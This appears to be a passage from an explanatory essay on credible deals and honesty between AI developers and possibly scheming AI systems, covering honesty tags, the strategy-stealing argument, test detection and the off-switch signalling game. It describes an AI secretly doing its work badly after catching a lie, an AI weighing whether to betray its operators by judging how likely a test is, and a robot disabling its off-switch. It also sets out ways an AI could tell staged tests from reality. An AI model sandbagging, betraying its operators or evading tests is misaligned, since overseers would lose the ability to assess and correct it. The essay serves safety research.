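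The model must still believe that it will be compensated, which may happen many years later. Finnveden says that delayed compensation would not attract an AI that cares only about the next year, and that developers could not offer as much as an AI might gain from a very promising chance to take over the world. Redwood Research's earlier article, *Making deals with early schemers*, says that deals are most likely to be useful with an AI that already has some basic trust in its developers.

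Finnveden applies the rule about deals to past work and objects to one experiment with "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to hide harmful behaviour. The experiment resembled a deal, but the researchers did not follow through even when the model confessed. He approves more of an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish, who works on model welfare at Anthropic. According to Transformer, they gave Claude 3 Opus the chance to object to tasks, sometimes with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes it chose. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time when they offered one, and they donated the $4,000. However, the money affected its behaviour no more than an offer to take its objections to Fish. The experiment helps to establish a record of kept promises, but it is not good evidence that payment works.

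Finnveden notes that even in that experiment, the original prompt contained false statements about how Anthropic trained the model. In similar cases, he suggests adding a disclaimer that other information may be false but that the researchers will keep these particular promises.

### What a company would promise

Finnveden, Mia Taylor and Max Dalton wrote the Forethought draft to show what such a policy might look like. They describe the draft as a rough research note and call the company that adopts the policy MAGMA.

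MAGMA promises not to intentionally deceive an AI in any statement between two markers called honesty tags. Only designated administrators may use the tags, and the company filters the tags out of everything customers send. It also trains its models to distinguish the real tags from close imitations. A compliance officer reviews every recorded use and publishes a quarterly report. The company also promises not to retaliate against anyone who exposes a violation.

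The promise has two exceptions. A model's initial training text may contain the tags next to false statements, because people will discuss the tags online and some of what they write will be wrong. MAGMA may also test a model with false statements inside the tags if the model must withstand any possible input and MAGMA cannot filter the tags out, but it must first train that model not to treat the tags as a sign of truth.

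Most tests can continue without the tags. MAGMA may still put a model in an invented emergency or give it a fake opportunity to escape. It may even make a false offer, as long as the model understands the policy and so knows that nothing guarantees an offer without tags. Researchers may also create models that don't know about the policy, perhaps because they believe they are human. They must not make false offers of cooperation to these models, which cannot notice that the tags are missing. (The exception for models that must withstand any input applies here too.)

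In ordinary conversation, a model should infer very little from the absence of tags. If only 1% of true statements carry them, a missing tag multiplies the odds that a statement is true by about 0.99. The tags would become less useful if the company started adding them to routine messages, because models might then distrust untagged messages.

In the draft, MAGMA says it intends to compensate AIs for harm but makes no firm commitment. For now, it keeps the parameters of every model it has deployed, and the prompts from situations in which it deceived a model, so it can work out later what it owes.

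### How a model could check the policy

If a company announces its policy early, people will discuss it online, and later models will be trained on these discussions. A capable model might recognise that the discussions are real, or conclude that a company is unlikely to have forged so many. Under the draft, the company also tries to include internal messages, code and records of how it has used the tags, and it must not remove examples of violations. This resembles the rule that a prosecutor must disclose evidence that helps the defence.

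However, all of this reaches the model through the company. A company willing to lie inside the tags might also forge the records, so they help only to the extent that forging them is difficult or risky.

*A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* considers, in a footnote, a cryptographic check on whether the honesty string is real. The company would keep the string secret, so that outsiders could not use it to deceive the model, but would publish its *hash*, a short code that can be calculated from the string but does not reveal it. A model that saw the string could calculate the hash and compare it with the published one. But a language model cannot easily do this calculation without an external tool, and the company could falsify the tool's answer. Another footnote suggests signing a contract to pay penalties for violations.

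The draft leaves open what to do about beliefs that developers implant without using words, by training a model or altering its internal activity. A model cannot check whether such a belief came with honesty tags. Finnveden would let developers implant a false belief only where the policy would also let them state it, and Forethought tentatively favours a similar rule.

### A cheaper imitation of every honest offer

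A LessWrong post, *Strategy stealing argument against AI dealmaking*, asks why a company would keep its promises to an AI. In its example, an employee suggests offering a possibly untrustworthy AI shares in the company if a panel of judges decides in ten years that it has followed its instructions. A colleague replies that the company could instead show the AI fake contracts and train it on documents about similar deals that the company had supposedly honoured. The AI would behave as it would if the offer were real, and the company would keep its shares.

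The argument has four premises: for every honest offer, there is a deceptive one that the AI cannot tell apart from it; the AI will therefore behave the same way whichever it receives; the deceptive offer costs the developer less; and a rational developer will choose the cheaper way to get the same behaviour. If these premises hold, the developer should never make an honest offer. An AI that can follow the argument will then ignore every offer, so deception will not work either.

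If the AI doesn't believe the developer, the developer is in the same position as the prosecutor who could not bind himself, and has a reason to look for a way to commit to its promise. Suppose the shares are worth $2 million, and the company signs a contract to pay $10 million if it cheats. If there is a 30% chance that someone will expose the deception, cheating costs $3 million on average, which is more than the shares are worth. Legal rights for AIs could have a similar effect. Transformer reports that the law professor Peter Salib wants AIs to be able to own property and make contracts. Pan thinks this would make deals easier to enforce but is not strictly necessary. In either case, the AI has to believe that the contract or the law exists.

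Several commenters on the *Strategy stealing argument against AI dealmaking* reject its first premise. One argues that true information leaks into invented situations in many ways, and that keeping it out could take more resources than honouring the deal. An AI might also ask for evidence that is hard to forge, such as having the deal arranged by a particular person whose writing style it knows. If it then caught the developer lying, it might secretly do its work badly.

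Another commenter cites a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to work through an invented inbox. By this account, the word "the" in "read over the new unread emails" was enough to make the scenario look suspicious, perhaps because it implied a context that did not exist. Someone who invents a share agreement without ever having set one up could make a similar slip. However, a developer can correct each slip and try again.

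Other replies argue that the developer should consider more than one offer. Suppose an AI's help is worth 5 to the developer each time and the promised payment costs 2. A developer that keeps its word gains 3 per deal, while one that cheats gains 5 once, if later AIs find out and refuse to deal with it. If each deal has a probability d of being followed by another, a developer that keeps its word gains 3/(1 − d) in total on average, which is more than 5 when d is above 40%.

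The commenter who makes this point also acknowledges that it is weaker if the early deals are small and the important ones few. If the last deal is ten times as large and nothing follows it, the developer gains 30 by being honest and 50 by cheating. A long record of kept promises would then be poor evidence that the developer will honor the most important deal, unless something else binds it to do so.

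### Can a capable system be sure that its surroundings are real?

Some people hope that an AI will refrain from harm if it cannot tell whether an opportunity to betray its operators is real or staged, since it may decide that the risk of being punished in a test is too great. If betrayal gains the AI G in a real situation and costs it 1 in a test, it will hold back only if it puts the probability of a test above G/(1 + G). This threshold is 90% when G is 9 and 99.9% when G is 999, so developers have to maintain more doubt when the AI could gain more from a real betrayal. Doubt also does not deter an AI that does not care about the punishment.

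Critics of the plan argue that the real world differs from any simulation in ways that a very capable system could check. The real world is big enough to explain where the AI and its makers came from, and it contains far more computing power than the AI does. If the AI trades brilliantly on a stock market, it can watch vast numbers of people react with human intelligence. Developers could easily fake a billion trades only if the trades were stupid.

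These critics accept that developers could, in principle, intercept every check and falsify the result, or even give the AI a false memory of having done the check. But the AI might respond by factoring a large number with the computing power it supposedly has, and using the factors throughout its later work. If the developers had faked the factors, that work would start to produce errors, and they would have to find and repair every one as the AI became more capable. The critics say that anyone who understood an AI's mind well enough to do this could use the same understanding to build one that did not need fooling.

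However, the plan requires only that the AI cannot rule out a simulation, not that it mistakes one for reality. Suppose 90% of the situations it meets are staged, and it notices something wrong in 90% of those but never in a real one. When it notices nothing wrong, the chance that the situation is real is still only 53%. If it could spot 99% of staged situations, the chance would be 92%. An AI can therefore be fairly good at recognising tests and still be unsure whether a situation is real, but an excellent one would have little doubt. The critics' case is strong for a system far more capable than its developers, but weaker for one that only sometimes catches their mistakes.

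Recent models sometimes recognise tests. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown signs of this in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment, especially when the scenarios were strange. During one conversation about politics, it replied, "I think you're testing me." The figure doesn't measure how many tests the model can detect, because it may have had suspicions it did not mention. It also doesn't show how often the model would suspect a real user.

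Anthropic said that the finding did not undermine its view that the model was safe, but called it an urgent sign that tests need to be more realistic. More realistic tests would better show how models behave outside them. But they would also make real offers harder to tell from staged ones, unless developers reserved some signal for real offers.

Another response is to train a model to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic asks this of Claude in its guidance. Claude may say that it suspects a test, but it should remember that the consequences may be real. Anthropic also warns that someone may deceive Claude to provoke a harmful intervention, and that Claude may not be able to detect this within one conversation. If Claude has doubts about a task, it should therefore raise concerns or decline to continue before it considers anything more drastic. Like a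 spending limit, this reduces the harm that a false belief can do. It helps less when a model is offered a deal, because the right response may depend on whether the offer is real.

### A helper that shares the person's goal

Much of this distrust arises because people and AIs may want different things. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, study a case in which they want the same thing but only the person knows what it is. Their example is a robot that helps someone make risotto. She tells it which recipes she prefers, and it estimates her tastes from these choices. It can then make a new recipe immediately, keep to the usual one, or propose the new one and let her decide whether to switch the robot off. Its payoff is how much she likes the result.

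She has no reason to lie to this robot, because it will use whatever she says to choose what seems best for her, and a lie can only make it choose worse. The mechanic was tempted to exaggerate only because he and the car's owner wanted different amounts of work done.

The robot may still have a reason to ignore her if she makes mistakes. Suppose it thinks a new recipe is equally likely to be 3 points better than her usual one or 1 point worse. If the robot makes the new recipe immediately, it gains 1 point on average. If she always recognises the better recipe, letting her decide gains 1.5, so the robot should leave her in control. If she chooses wrongly 30% of the time, letting her decide gains 0.9, which is less than the robot gains by acting immediately. Benavoli and colleagues proved that a robot that is certain of her tastes never does best by deferring to someone who makes such errors.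 They interpret a refusal to defer as disabling the off-switch, and conclude that developers should build systems that represent their own uncertainty.

Her mistakes may also create an exception to the rule about honesty. Suppose she would enjoy the new recipe more, but a random error will make her reject it. Benavoli and colleagues say her best message is then one that makes the robot wrongly favour the usual recipe too. Their later paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), adds that she must know in advance which choice she will make. They expect the exception to disappear when the two interact repeatedly, but have not proved this.

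The exception is doubtful even in a single interaction. If the new recipe is worth 8 to her and the usual one 6, an honest message could lead a confident robot to make the new one, whereas the lie gives her only 6. The lie is better only if her choice in the moment matters more than what she would enjoy.

The main result depends on the model's assumption that the robot shares her goal. Developers cannot assume this about a real AI system, and they stage tests partly to find out whether it is true.
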